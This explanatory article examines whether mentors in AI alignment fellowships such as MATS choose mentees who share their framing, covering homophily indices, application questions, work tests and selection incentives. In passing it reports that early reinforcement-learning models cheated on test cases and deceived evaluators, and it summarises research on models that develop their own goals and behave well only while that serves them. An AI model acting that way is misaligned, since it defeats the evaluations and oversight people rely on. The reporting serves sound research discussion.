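# Selection of like-minded mentees in AI alignment research

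## What does it mean to select for shared assumptions?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Newcomers often enter the field through a fellowship, which is a few months of funded, full-time research under a senior researcher, the mentor. Far more people apply than mentors can supervise, so mentors have to choose. If they mostly choose people who already share their assumptions about why AI is dangerous and what would help, new researchers will tend to think like the established ones, which may narrow the field's range of ideas. It is hard to establish whether mentors do this, because researchers can end up thinking alike even when their mentors have no preference for agreement.

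### One goal, different problems

Most alignment researchers want roughly the same outcome, which is powerful AI that does not deceive people, seize control from them or kill them. They disagree about what stands in the way. This disagreement exists among the mentors at MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a fellowship based in Berkeley and London that planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. One mentor, Neel Nanda, works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. He looks for the obstacles between where the field is now and where it needs to be by the time of AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and keeps only those that researchers can study on today's models. He is flexible about methods, so a fellow might take apart a model's internals or simply read its written reasoning to work out, say, why it did something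 that looked alarming.

Abram Demski's stream at the same fellowship works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means to be an agent with goals. He wants to clarify when humans can justifiably trust an AI system. His fellows need to produce and evaluate proofs.

Nanda's program makes most sense if lessons from today's models carry over to much more capable ones, while Demski's does if the missing piece is conceptual and experiments on current models can't supply it. Someone who rejects the assumption behind either program can admire its work and still think it irrelevant.

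Interpretability and agent foundations are *agendas*, or lines of research with their own problems and methods. A *framing* is the set of assumptions beneath an agenda about what the danger is, what makes it hard to address, and what kind of work would help. People working on the same agenda can have different framings. For example, two people may run the same interpretability experiments with very different ideas of what the experiments are for.

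People also interpret the same evidence differently. Jan Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), grants that early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning (training by reward) cheated on test cases and deceived people in evaluations, yet he thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at the AI company Anthropic and thanks Leike for comments, rates most current language models as pretty well aligned but still considers alignment hard and unsolved. The two seem to differ mostly about later systems, so a mentor who asked applicants only about today's models might miss the disagreement. People also differ on how far effort can reduce the risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports Ryan Greenblatt's view that existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7%, given political will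 for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

### How a mentored fellowship works

A *stream* is one mentor, or a small group of mentors, with the fellows they take on. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, each stream centers on a research agenda, so an applicant who picks a stream also picks its agenda. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. After several rounds of assessment, streams and applicants rank each other, and a matching procedure uses both sets of rankings to produce a single offer.

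Fellows then work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks on a stipend of $1,600 a week. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and usually also have a research manager, who tracks progress and helps with stalled projects. According to the MATS guide for applicants (2026), most fellows scope their project with the mentor in the early weeks, then refine a research plan and present a poster at the end. Many stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS estimates makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program. They need their mentor's endorsement for the extension, so the mentor's opinion counts both at admission and three months later.

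Mentors differ widely in how much they dictate. In one cybersecurity stream, the mentors assign the direction and let fellows choose the tactics. Demski discusses his current research and the fellows' interests with them, aiming to settle on a topic by week two. In the "megastream", a pool of mentors from several organizations, dozens of researchers pitch projects, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences.

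Mentor places are scarce because supervision takes the time of people who are themselves scarce. For MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. He concluded that a senior researcher can guide only a limited number of juniors before quality drops, even where there is money for more. The odds for applicants are correspondingly poor: in summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, or 5.7%, by the count in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

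Part of the scarcity is a decision by the program, though. In *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a MATS representative reported that the program accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 and 27% of them for winter 2026. Some selection among framings could happen at this stage, before any prospective mentee applies.

### Four things a mentor may match on

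When a mentor takes one applicant and turns down another, agreement is only one of the possible reasons.

The simplest selection criterion is general ability to do research, whatever the topic. Arthur Conmy, whose MATS stream tests interpretability techniques on safety problems, puts great weight on fast execution because he finds it easier to steer a fellow's project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch.

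The skills needed for a particular project are narrower. Demski describes fit with his stream as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. A fellow with almost no mathematics would struggle with the proofs, and one with no philosophy might not see which assumptions and theorems are useful. A stream on AI control, which includes monitoring models and defending against their sabotage, calls for solid Python skills.

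Research taste is judgment about which research questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Teichman's report describes it as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate, and includes in it the ability to scope a project sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance.

Mentors can also select for belief in their framing, which means agreement with them about the danger, the difficulty and the remedy. The Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit that seeks mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, comes close to asking for this when it invites applicants who would be excited by the research direction in one of its blog posts. But excitement doesn't reliably show agreement, because a mathematician could love the problem and doubt that solving it will make anyone safer.

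People in the field disagree about which of these should count. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a post by Ryan Kidd, one of the directors of MATS, one critic complained that by the end of a recent program half the fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. The critic was pessimistic about recruiting people who do not care deeply about that risk. The MATS representative rejected the figure and replied that mentors increasingly want execution, and that most of the technical mentors the critic admires think fellows can learn strategy and taste on the job. A third participant, who had mentored at MATS, doubted that concern about existential risk was a good key metric for technical researchers. This mentor wanted people driven to understand how intelligence works, and had picked fellows who seemed happy to sit and think for the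 whole program.

That last criterion is hard to classify. A liking for deep questions is a matter of taste, but it also fits a framing in which nobody can make AI safe without first understanding intelligence. Skills and framing overlap in the same way. Someone with years of experience in logic and philosophy has the skills Demski needs, and is probably also more likely than most to think alignment is a conceptual problem. A mentor who selected only for skills could still end up with a like-minded group.

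### Homophily and how to measure it

Sociologists use the term *homophily* for the tendency of similar people to form ties more often than chance would produce. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) traces the standard use of the term to a 1954 study of friendship by Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton. They separated status homophily (similarity in, for example, race, age or education) from value homophily (similarity in attitudes and beliefs). A mentor's preference for applicants with the same framing would be value homophily.

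"More often than chance" requires a baseline. If 90% of applicants hold the mentor's framing, a mentor who draws names from a hat will get about 90% like-minded fellows. McPherson and colleagues call that baseline homophily, and whatever exceeds it inbreeding homophily. The sociologist James Coleman proposed an index for the excess in 1958, which Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2007), in *An Economic Model of Friendship*, write as

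IH = (H − w) / (1 − w)

The index (H − w)/(1 − w) has been used to study friendships in American high schools, where w is a group's share of the school and H is the share of the group's friendships that stay inside the group. When the index is adapted to a mentor, w is the share of the applicant pool that holds the mentor's framing, and H is the share of the chosen fellows who hold it. The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the largest excess possible. The index is therefore 0 for a mentor whose fellows match the pool and 1 for a mentor whose fellows all share the framing.

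The division matters because the same H can be close to chance for one group and far above it for another. Currarini and colleagues imagine two groups, one making up 95% of a population and the other 5%, each with 96% of its friendships inside the group. The formula gives 0.2 for the large group and about 0.96 for the small one.

If half of an applicant pool holds framing A, and a mentor who also holds A selects ten fellows, nine of whom hold A, then w = 0.5, H = 0.9 and IH = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. This puts the group four fifths of the way from the mix expected under random selection to a group made up entirely of A-holders. If 80% of the pool had held A, the same nine fellows would give an index of only 0.5.

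The index works for ideas as well as people. *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (2012) applies it to citations between scientific papers in ten subject classes, using the citations its model treats as random. One class held 8% of the papers, and 69% of its random citations went to papers in the same class, giving an index of 0.67. Another class held 10% of the papers, and 10% of its random citations stayed within the class, giving an index of zero.

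The index is negative when a mentor picks fewer like-minded people than expected by chance, and the formula as written can fall far below −1. For example, it gives −19 when w = 0.95 and the mentor picks no like-minded people. The manual for *netseg*, a software package for measuring segregation, describes a version that runs from −1 to 1 (RDocumentation, 2025). Dividing by w whenever H is below w gives that range.

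The other problem, sample size, is more serious. Someone drawing ten names at random from a large, evenly split pool would get nine or more A-holders about once in a hundred tries, so for a single mentor with ten fellows, a score of 0.8 is fairly good evidence of something other than chance. But a program with 120 fellows and 100 mentors has few streams that large. A mentor with one fellow from such a pool scores either 1 or −1 regardless of intent, so anyone using the index on a real fellowship has to combine results from many mentors.

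### Three routes to a like-minded group

Suppose the combined index is 0.8. Applicants may have sorted themselves, with A-holders applying to the mentor who holds A and everyone else applying elsewhere (self-selection). The mentor may have favored A-holders from a mixed set of applicants (mentor selection). Or the mentor may have taken a mixed group whose members adopted A during the program (conversion). The invented figures below show the share of A-holders at four points for each process acting alone.

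| Route | Whole applicant pool | Applicants to this mentor | Fellows on arrival | Fellows at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Mentor selection | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Conversion | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |

An observer who surveys the fellows at the end and compares them with the whole pool gets 0.8 in every row, even though the mentor favored agreement only in the middle row. In the self-selection case, the index falls to zero when the fellows are compared with the people who applied to that mentor. McPherson and colleagues warn that inbreeding homophily, as they use the term, includes the effects of social structure and correlated traits as well as personal preference, so a high value does not prove that people were chosen for their similarity.

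Research on other kinds of ties suggests that similarity between connected people normally comes from a mixture of preference and circumstance. Kossinets and Watts (2009), in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, followed the email of 30,396 people at an American university for an academic year. They distinguished choice homophily, which comes from preference, from induced homophily, which comes from the limited set of people a person can meet. Similar pairs were more likely than average to form new ties. But mutual acquaintances and shared activities heavily constrained who met whom, and the two kinds of homophily reinforced each other, so even a modest preference for similar people could lead to a striking pattern of similarity.

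Groups can also be equally homophilous through different mixtures of preference and opportunity. In *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks*, Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2009) estimated how much students preferred friends of their own race and how much they simply met more of them. The preferences were roughly similar across races, with a friendship with someone of another race worth about 65 to 85 percent of a same-race one. The bias toward meeting students of the same race was almost zero for white students and very strong for Asian and Black students. Currarini, Jackson and Pin stress that these estimates depend on a model that leaves out other forces.

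Kossinets and Watts could set conversion aside because a friend's influence does not change someone's age or gender, but a mentor's influence can change a mentee's framing. Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, studied a close parallel, the training of young biomedical scientists. They argue that people pair up on the few attributes that matter most for the relationship and then absorb attitudes they never considered when choosing. After correcting for who had paired with whom, they found from advisees' patenting that advisees took up their advisers' orientation toward commercial science. By the same logic, a fellow could join a stream for the mentor's engineering skill and leave with the mentor's framing. This need not be sinister, since three months of argument with an expert ought to change some minds if the expert is right.

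Recording each applicant's views before the mentors choose, and again at the end, would distinguish the cases in the table, but some ambiguity would remain. An applicant may have picked up framing A from the mentor's essays a year earlier, in which case what looks like self-selection began as influence. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that researchers using observational data generally need strong assumptions to tell whether people formed ties because they were alike or became alike through those ties. They must make these assumptions either about how the social process works or about how completely they have measured the traits that matter.

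## How do application questions, work tests and reading requirements filter applicants?

Mentors assess applicants through written questions, proposals, trial projects, interviews and references. They rarely ask outright whether an applicant agrees with them, but a preference for agreement could affect any of these steps.

### Knowing a framing and accepting it

A mentor can require applicants to know a framing without requiring them to believe it, just as an atheist can get top marks in a theology exam. One way to tell whether a mentor also requires belief is to ask if an informed skeptic, who has read everything the mentor has written and thinks the premises are mistaken, could do well without lying or keeping quiet about the disagreement. If not, the mentor is asking for belief as well as knowledge.

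A requirement that tests only knowledge can still produce a like-minded group, because most people who have read forty essays about a problem think it matters. Mentors also grade the answers, so they have to decide whether a skeptic's objection is perceptive or confused. They publish their questions but not their grades, so there is much better public evidence of what they ask for than of what they reward.

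### Written questions

MATS grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). For the summer 2022 round, SERI asked each mentor for questions that could identify people they would be happy to supervise. Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions. Kidd, Warlop and ozhang (2022) wrote in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* that the ideal applicant had "an understanding of the AI alignment research landscape". Those admitted spent four weeks reading about an agenda and two more on a trial project to test fit, so mentors could assess them again just after they had studied the agenda.

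By winter 2022 there were 17 mentors. SERI warned that some of the application questions were quite hard, and advised that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. That gave applicants a reason to study one mentor's framing closely and ignore the rest. People could also apply with their own research proposal and no mentor, but SERI expected to be more selective with them.

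Evan Hubinger's questions show how a mentor can test knowledge of a framing while leaving room for dissent. He works at Anthropic and co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on the danger that a model develops its own goals in training and behaves well only while that serves them. On *Deceptive Alignment*, the MATS page for his stream, he asked applicants to summarize the paper's most important arguments without using any of its special terms, which made it hard to pass by repeating phrases. Applicants then chose one of three essay prompts. The first was to say which argument in the paper is "most likely to be wrong" and explain why, which gave informed skeptics a good opportunity to present their objections.

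The other two prompts rest on more assumptions. One was whether most existential risk from AI comes from inner alignment (whether the trained model's goals match the ones it was trained on), from outer alignment (whether those were the right goals to train on), or from neither. An applicant may answer "neither", but someone who doubts that AI poses an existential risk has to dispute the question's premise. The last prompt was to describe a way to structure training to reduce inner alignment problems, which assumes that such problems exist.

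Applicants to Nate Soares and Vivek Hebbar's stream had to attempt either a group of three problems or a single one beginning "Solve alignment given these relaxations", as someone helping to run the stream confirmed in the discussion under SERI's winter 2022 announcement. A relaxation is an assumption that makes a problem easier. To choose useful steps, applicants have to reason from the mentors' view of what makes alignment hard. Skeptics of that view can do this, but few will want to.

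Vanessa Kosoy's selection questions were mathematical problems. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents that are roughly rational and have limited computing power. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on its author's views about AI risk, so her questions are the least able of all these to detect an applicant's framing of it. In MATS's *Agent Foundations*, Kosoy even links to a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, a theory from her own agenda. The problems do filter heavily for mathematical training, since she wants people who know fields such as general topology and functional analysis. One person who looked at them after the deadline could see tedious proofs for two, couldn't see how to approach a third, and wanted to know what skill they were meant to test.

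### Project proposals

Unlike a proof, a proposal shows what an applicant would choose to work on. Lee Sharkey, who develops interpretability methods, selected applicants partly on the basis of a proposal he asked them to write. He explains in MATS's *AI Interpretability*, an older page that collects several mentors' criteria, that mentorship works best when fellows are driven to pursue their project, which often means they chose it.

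Most of Sharkey's criteria are skills, such as scientific thinking, mathematics, engineering, and enough conscientiousness to finish things. Another criterion, about safety research, asks how deeply the applicant has engaged with the relevant literature and whether their chosen directions are "consistent with a well developed theory of impact", an account of how the research would make AI safer. The literature question tests knowledge, but it is less clear whether the impact question tests knowledge or agreement with Sharkey. He doesn't say the theory has to be his, so an applicant who expects interpretability to help for quite different reasons could pass. But the theories that look well developed to an expert are probably often the ones the expert has spent years developing.

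Sharkey also listed example projects and predicted that proposing something else would have a neutral effect on an applicant's chances. He explained that he is most excited by people who can come up with good directions and carry them out independently, but expects most people to be worse than he is at coming up with directions that he in particular finds interesting.

The second reason has more to do with similarity than with quality. A weak idea would hurt the applicant's chances, but so would a strong idea that didn't interest Sharkey. His forecast is also an average, and there can be a lot of selection even when the average effect is zero. Suppose that proposing a project raises the chances of half the people who do it, because he likes their direction, and lowers the chances of the other half by the same amount. The average effect is zero, but the proposers who get in disproportionately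 share his interests. Nobody has published figures that would show whether this happened.

Sharkey has since narrowed the range of projects he wants. MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, the current page for his stream, repeats the criteria for fellows almost word for word, but adds that projects should at least be informed by stochastic parameter decomposition, a method his team developed for breaking a neural network into simpler parts. He considers it the most likely remedy for the flaws of the field's dominant approach. He still refuses to assign directions, because he thinks good research needs intrinsic motivation, so he is looking for people who will want to build on his method without being told to.

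### Twelve hours of research

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has one of the most demanding applications in the field. In his 2025 round, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up of what they learned. About 32 people advanced to a five-week online exploration phase, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About 8 of them, chosen mostly for their work in the sprint, advanced to the 12-week research phase. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gave the same numbers for the following round.

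Nanda justifies all this effort by saying it lets him find the best applicants instead of the ones with the best credentials, though he acknowledges that his judgments are still very noisy. His earlier cohort, where five of the eight fellows had done almost no interpretability before, is some evidence for this. The test evidently admits newcomers to the agenda, but this doesn't show that it admits people who doubt the agenda, since newcomers may already be convinced of it.

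Twelve hours of work can show a mentor whether someone writes clearly, runs sensible experiments and is honest about weak evidence. These qualities don't depend on the applicant's framing, but the choice of problem might. Nanda told applicants he was open to anything that showed strong research skill, but would be more excited by work that matched his interests. He supplied a long list of suggested problems and explained that he had become fairly pessimistic about reverse-engineering networks completely. An applicant who spent the 12 hours on complete reverse-engineering because they still believed in it would be showing him that they disagreed. But he also said his ideal application would teach him something new, so a good enough result from an unfashionable direction ought to succeed.

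On the older MATS page, after listing skills such as skepticism and a willingness to get one's hands dirty, he named one more factor, "shared research taste". He meant that he wanted to mentor people who were excited about the same kinds of research questions as he was. He called the criterion fuzzy, recommended against trying to optimize for it, and said he mentioned it only to be transparent. This is the plainest published statement by a MATS mentor that similarity to the mentor counts. An informed skeptic who loves looking inside models would still meet the criterion.

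The length of the task also filters out some applicants. Nanda suggested that people should probably not do the application if it didn't sound fun to them. People who find 12 hours of interpretability fun are more likely than others to think applying is worthwhile.

Nanda's choice of the 32 write-ups he found interesting can also determine who reaches several other mentors. In one cohort, five people who did not advance past the exploration phase found other MATS mentors through it. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now works with him, told summer 2026 applicants through MATS that he would interview people from the sprint whom Nanda did not take.

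### Expected reading

In its guide to getting in, MATS tells applicants that they "should already be familiar with AI risk models" and that it wants people "genuinely committed" to alignment, security and responsible governance, as opposed to a general career in AI. Familiarity is a matter of knowledge, while commitment requires agreement, but only with the broad goal of reducing catastrophic risk, which nearly every framing in the field includes. The requirement separates people inside the field from people outside it, but it would do little to separate, say, an agent-foundations theorist from someone who wants to experiment on current models.

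MATS is not entirely consistent about how much applicants need to know beforehand. When it announced its winter 2027 round, it invited technical researchers with no machine-learning experience and said it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. But it describes a stricter condition for the empirical track, its largest, where it wants fellows who can say why a line of work "meaningfully reduces frontier risk", and not just whether it will produce a publication. An applicant who is skeptical of one agenda could make that argument for another, but someone who is only fascinated by neural networks could not make it honestly.

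Individual mentors expect more specific reading. Victoria Krakovna, who studies deceptive alignment at Google DeepMind, wants applicants to be familiar with that topic and several others, including AI control and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). In MATS's *Victoria Krakovna*, she says this makes it easier for the team to be "on the same page about the goals of the project". She also wants people who can notice and express disagreement and are then "willing to commit to the team's direction". A skeptic can meet this last requirement, which doesn't test knowledge or agreement, by voicing doubts and still working in the direction the team chooses.

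Besides proofs, Abram Demski requires applicants to have some fluency in probability and expected utility theory, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*. He would also like them to know Updateless Decision Theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. He also prefers, less strongly, that they know Logical Induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Much of the work on both comes from a small circle of alignment researchers. A gifted logician in a philosophy department may never have encountered either, while someone who has read the alignment forums for years probably has, along with the framing in which these theories matter. The logician could still be accepted, since Demski prefers this knowledge but doesn't require it.

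Assigning reading only after the first round can remove much of this bias. Dan Murfet and Jesse Hoogland apply singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to AI safety. In MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, they say they don't expect applicants to have heard of it, but ask those who pass the first round to do some background reading. Applicants don't lose out if nobody around them knew the theory, and the mentors still get to talk to people who know the basics. However, newcomers first learn the theory from a reading list its advocates chose, shortly before those advocates decide on their applications.

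### Interviews and references

Interviews are the filter best suited to checking whether applicants agree with a mentor's views, because the mentor can keep asking why. One applicant to the summer 2024 round, which had 40 mentors, published an unusually full account of what mentors asked. Twelve mentors invited this applicant to interview and five made offers, both unusually high numbers. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. In the most common exercise, the applicant came up with research ideas for a question the mentor planned to study, while the mentor pressed for detail. No mentor asked why the applicant was interested in their stream.

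The written questions mattered less than the applicant had expected. The applicant answered 13 mentors' questions and got three interviews from them, but one offer came from a mentor whose questions the applicant hadn't had time to answer. Research experience close to the mentor's interests seemed to matter much more. Mentors were interested in two items on the résumé, a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models and work on testing how autonomously models can act. They asked little about the applicant's software engineering experience or survey paper on AI deception.

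This is weak evidence against the idea that mentors screen for belief, since a dozen of them could have asked about it and apparently didn't. But the applicant was atypical, and mentors may assume without asking that someone with experience in several of their agendas shares their beliefs. An applicant who brainstorms also accepts the mentor's question. One who spent the 15 minutes arguing that it was the wrong question might have had a different experience, but there is no account from anyone who tried.

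References filter applicants less directly. For winter 2027, MATS asked applicants for contact details of two referees and contacted them only for some of the candidates who advanced. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, referees fill in a form with MATS's own questions instead of writing a letter. A referee is unlikely to report on an applicant's views about what makes alignment hard. Still, a reference from within the field shows that somebody there has already worked with the applicant, and in summer 2026 references from AI safety organizations were more strongly associated with selection than other references. If an earlier supervisor chose the applicant partly because they agreed, a good reference from that supervisor could let this agreement influence selection even by a mentor who never asked about it.

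### Who never applies

Before any of these filters apply, people read a stream's description and decide whether to apply. The description of the MATS theory track opens with a bet that scaling up current empirical techniques will not settle some of the hardest questions in alignment, and that mathematical and philosophical foundations will matter once AI is much more capable. Anyone may apply, but a strong mathematician who thinks that experiments on today's models will settle those questions has little reason to, and the admissions data will not include people who decide against applying.

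A stream's description can appeal to like-minded applicants even when its selection criteria don't require agreement. MATS's *Team Shard* is named after shard theory, an account of how values form from many drives that particular situations trigger. Its mentors, Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, list only skills and experience as criteria: a quantitative degree, machine-learning projects, good programming, and the ability to write a paper. A skeptic of shard theory could meet all of them. The stream's description, though, credits shard theory with a string of successes and invites people to help formalize it. The mentors still leave room for skeptics by saying they are open to any conceptually motivated empirical work that makes powerful AI safer.

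MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists a possible interest in joining the center full-time by September 2027 among the essential items for the center's stream. Few people would consider a job on an agenda they thought mistaken, so although this item seems to be only about careers, it comes closer to requiring agreement with the agenda than anything Hubinger or Sharkey asks.

Some mentors invite applicants with different interests or views. One who works on security and benchmarks told applicants, through MATS, to expect a preference for people whose interests were as far as possible from those typical of San Francisco. Forethought, a research organization that studies how the transition to advanced AI might go, asks in MATS's *Forethought* for people who are "truth-seeking and open to changing their mind", which welcomes skeptics, though they may later be persuaded.

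Applicants reduce their chances of admission by being choosy about framings. SPAR, another program that pairs newcomers with mentors for AI safety research, reports in *Advice for applying* that people who applied to one or two projects in fall 2025 had a 13% chance of getting into at least one, compared with 20% for three to five projects and 33% for six to ten. The groups surely differ in other ways, such as how available and determined their members are. But each project decides separately, so someone who applies only to the two projects whose premises they find believable has fewer chances than a more flexible applicant.

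### From separate mentors to central review

At SPAR, mentors rather than staff choose whom to shortlist. MATS worked in much the same way for years. In 2024, it described its mentors as having "separate application, admissions, and mentorship", and for the summer 2025 round each mentor still reviewed applications independently, mainly on the answers to mentor questions and on research experience. Staff added some central review for winter 2026, according to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. Mentors still relied primarily on the application to their own stream, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. They could all read what a person had written for the other mentors, though, so an applicant who claimed to favor one framing to one mentor and a rival framing to another ran some risk of discovery.

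Summer 2026 was the first round in which every applicant outside Nanda's parallel process went through the same review before any mentor chose applicants. The stages MATS (2026) describes for that round differ in several ways from those MATS used for winter 2027.

| Stage | Summer 2026 | Winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicants describe their background and motivation and pick broad tracks. A language model screens out those clearly below the bar and suggests streams. | Applicants describe their background, write two longer answers, take a 20-minute reasoning test and name two references. Some tracks add questions of their own. |
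| 2 | Language models score applicants against rubrics. On the empirical track, about 600 advance. | Empirical applicants take one or two standard tests of research taste and coding. Those who advance, on every track, choose streams and answer the streams' questions. |
| 3 | Applicants choose streams, and each stream reviews and ranks its own applicants. | Mentors review applicants to their streams, often with interviews and work tests, and rank them. |

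For the empirical track in summer 2026, the rubrics fed a composite score, which MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* defines as

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. None of these measures belief. Before adding up the parts, however, the process multiplied the research skills score by a factor for relevance to the streams an applicant was interested in: 1 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant. If two people would otherwise earn equal marks on all three parts, the one with distant experience gets a composite 20% lower than the one with direct experience, because research skills make up half of the composite and that half shrinks by 40%. This rewards applicants for having already worked on similar problems, and people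 tend to work on problems they believe in.

MATS also gave applicants a theory-of-change score, from 0 to 100, for how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. Of everything in the central review, this score comes closest to measuring agreement, because an applicant can understand why others fear a risk and still rank it last. But an applicant who knows the reference ranking could reproduce it without agreeing with it.

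Only the first two stages were central. Mentors still chose among the applicants who passed, using whatever criteria they liked, and the change may or may not have affected whom they picked. The main difference was that a mentor in 2022 saw everyone who had answered that mentor's questions, while an empirical mentor in 2026 saw people who had already met a common standard of skill.

MATS moved more of its testing earlier for winter 2027. In summer 2026, the research-taste test was an option for each stream in the last stage, and about 394 of the roughly 600 empirical applicants at that stage took it, according to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. It now comes before applicants choose streams, along with a coding assessment of three to five hours. The general application is also longer. Most people finished the summer 2026 form in an hour or two, according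 to MATS, whereas the winter form takes a few hours, and more for several tracks.

Only the empirical track uses these standard tests. Theory applicants go straight from the general application to choosing streams, and they answer each stream's own questions, which can include a longer research proposal. Mentors on the theory track, which has the most explicit premises, still select applicants mostly through their own questions and judgment.

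## Why would a mentor favor applicants who accept the mentor's framing?

A mentor can prefer like-minded fellows without being vain or closed-minded. Supervision time is scarce, programs are short, and people tend to work harder on things they believe in. A mentor may also think that agreement shows good judgment. But most of these are reasons to select for traits that tend to accompany agreement, such as skill or enthusiasm for the problem, and an informed skeptic may have those traits too.

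### Little time and short projects

According to MATS, Demski and Sharkey each offer fellows an hour-long meeting a week by default, although Demski adds a two-hour group session. The weekly meetings total 12 hours over 12 weeks, so a mentor who spends the first three hours defending the agenda's premises has used a quarter of that time, just when fellows also need help choosing a project.

Organizations that hire researchers are short of supervisors too. Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS suggest that the shortage makes them extremely selective. They can't spare people to train juniors, so they look for candidates who need little supervision. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague who has worked with them. They give little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Teichman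 presents these findings as a synthesis of impressions, and they concern jobs, where a bad choice probably does more harm than in a three-month fellowship.

If employers rely on a mentor's word about former fellows, a mentor who vouches for weak researchers will lose credibility. The safe choice is an applicant whose thinking the mentor already finds sound, and people more readily judge an argument sound when they agree with its conclusion.

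Mentors with little time have good reason to turn away applicants who would need the framing explained to them, but informed skeptics already understand it. The fellows who take up too much time are those who keep reopening the question of whether the framing is right. Krakovna's request for people who voice disagreement and then commit to the team's direction deals with that problem without requiring them to accept the framing. Some arguments are also worth a mentor's time. One MATS mentor who works on collective intelligence and foresight asks for fellows "able+willing to teach me things".

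Deadlines give mentors another reason to favor applicants who accept their framing. MATS scheduled only 10 weeks for its autumn 2026 program and expects empirical fellows to finish with something concrete, such as a paper or a software tool. A fellow who spends four weeks deciding whether the agenda makes sense has six left for the work. But a mentor can avoid this delay by proposing projects that even a skeptic can start on the first day. The deadline is also least strict on the theory track, where premises matter most, because MATS expects many theory fellows to keep refining their results after the program.

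### Delegation and effort

In *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, the economist Eric Van den Steen (2005) uses a model to argue that when performance depends on correct decisions, people prefer to work with others who share their assumptions, because they expect those others to "do the right thing". In *Culture Clash* (2010), he finds that shared beliefs lead to more delegation, less monitoring, more effort and faster coordination, but also to less experimentation and less collection of information.

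Suppose a fellow makes 20 small decisions a week about what to try next, and the mentor hears about five. A fellow who shares the mentor's assumptions will probably make the other 15 much as the mentor would, while an equally skilled skeptic might make some of them differently. This gives the mentor a reason to favor the belief itself, and the reason is stronger the more freedom the fellow has. Van den Steen's theory similarly predicts the most homogeneity in firms where employees make important decisions. Demski and Sharkey therefore have more reason to want agreement than the mentors of the cybersecurity stream, who set the direction themselves.

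However, doing what the mentor would have done is right only if the mentor's assumptions are right. Van den Steen also concludes that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in homogeneity. In the version published five years later, *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010), he suggests that strong cultures may result from success rather than cause it. A mentor whose like-minded fellows have done well therefore can't conclude that they did well because they agreed.

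The argument from effort is weaker. Someone who gives an agenda a 60% chance of making AI safer expects three times as much good from an extra hour of work as someone who gives it 20%. If doing good were the only motive, the skeptic would work fewer hours. But fellows also want publications and jobs, and many enjoy the problem. On the older MATS page, Sharkey, who insists on intrinsic motivation, gave applicants a reason to do interpretability that was unrelated to safety. He called capable models "extremely interesting objects of study".

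Conmy comes closer to asking for belief when he says, through MATS, that it helps to be motivated to make interpretability useful and use it for safety. But an applicant can be eager to make a method useful while doubting that it will ever be enough. A mentor who wants hard work can look for it directly in an applicant's finished projects.

### Work close to the mentor's own

Mentors can do more for projects they understand well. Sharkey told applicants that he was open to supervising work on singular learning theory but had no expertise in it. He warned that signing up with him for such a project would be high risk, and said he was slightly less likely to take someone who proposed one. Conmy said on the same MATS page that he preferred talking about experiments to theory or philosophy, and suggested that other mentors might suit people who wanted more theoretical research.

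Mentors may also be better at judging work close to their own. A commenter on *Picking mentors for research programmes*, a 2023 account by a former MATS participant, advised fellows to make sure they could explain their project and its theory of impact to any other fellow or mentor in about three minutes. An interpretability researcher replied that this would be bad advice in interpretability, where understanding many good projects takes a lot of background. The researcher added that they had decent judgment about whether an interpretability project was any good.

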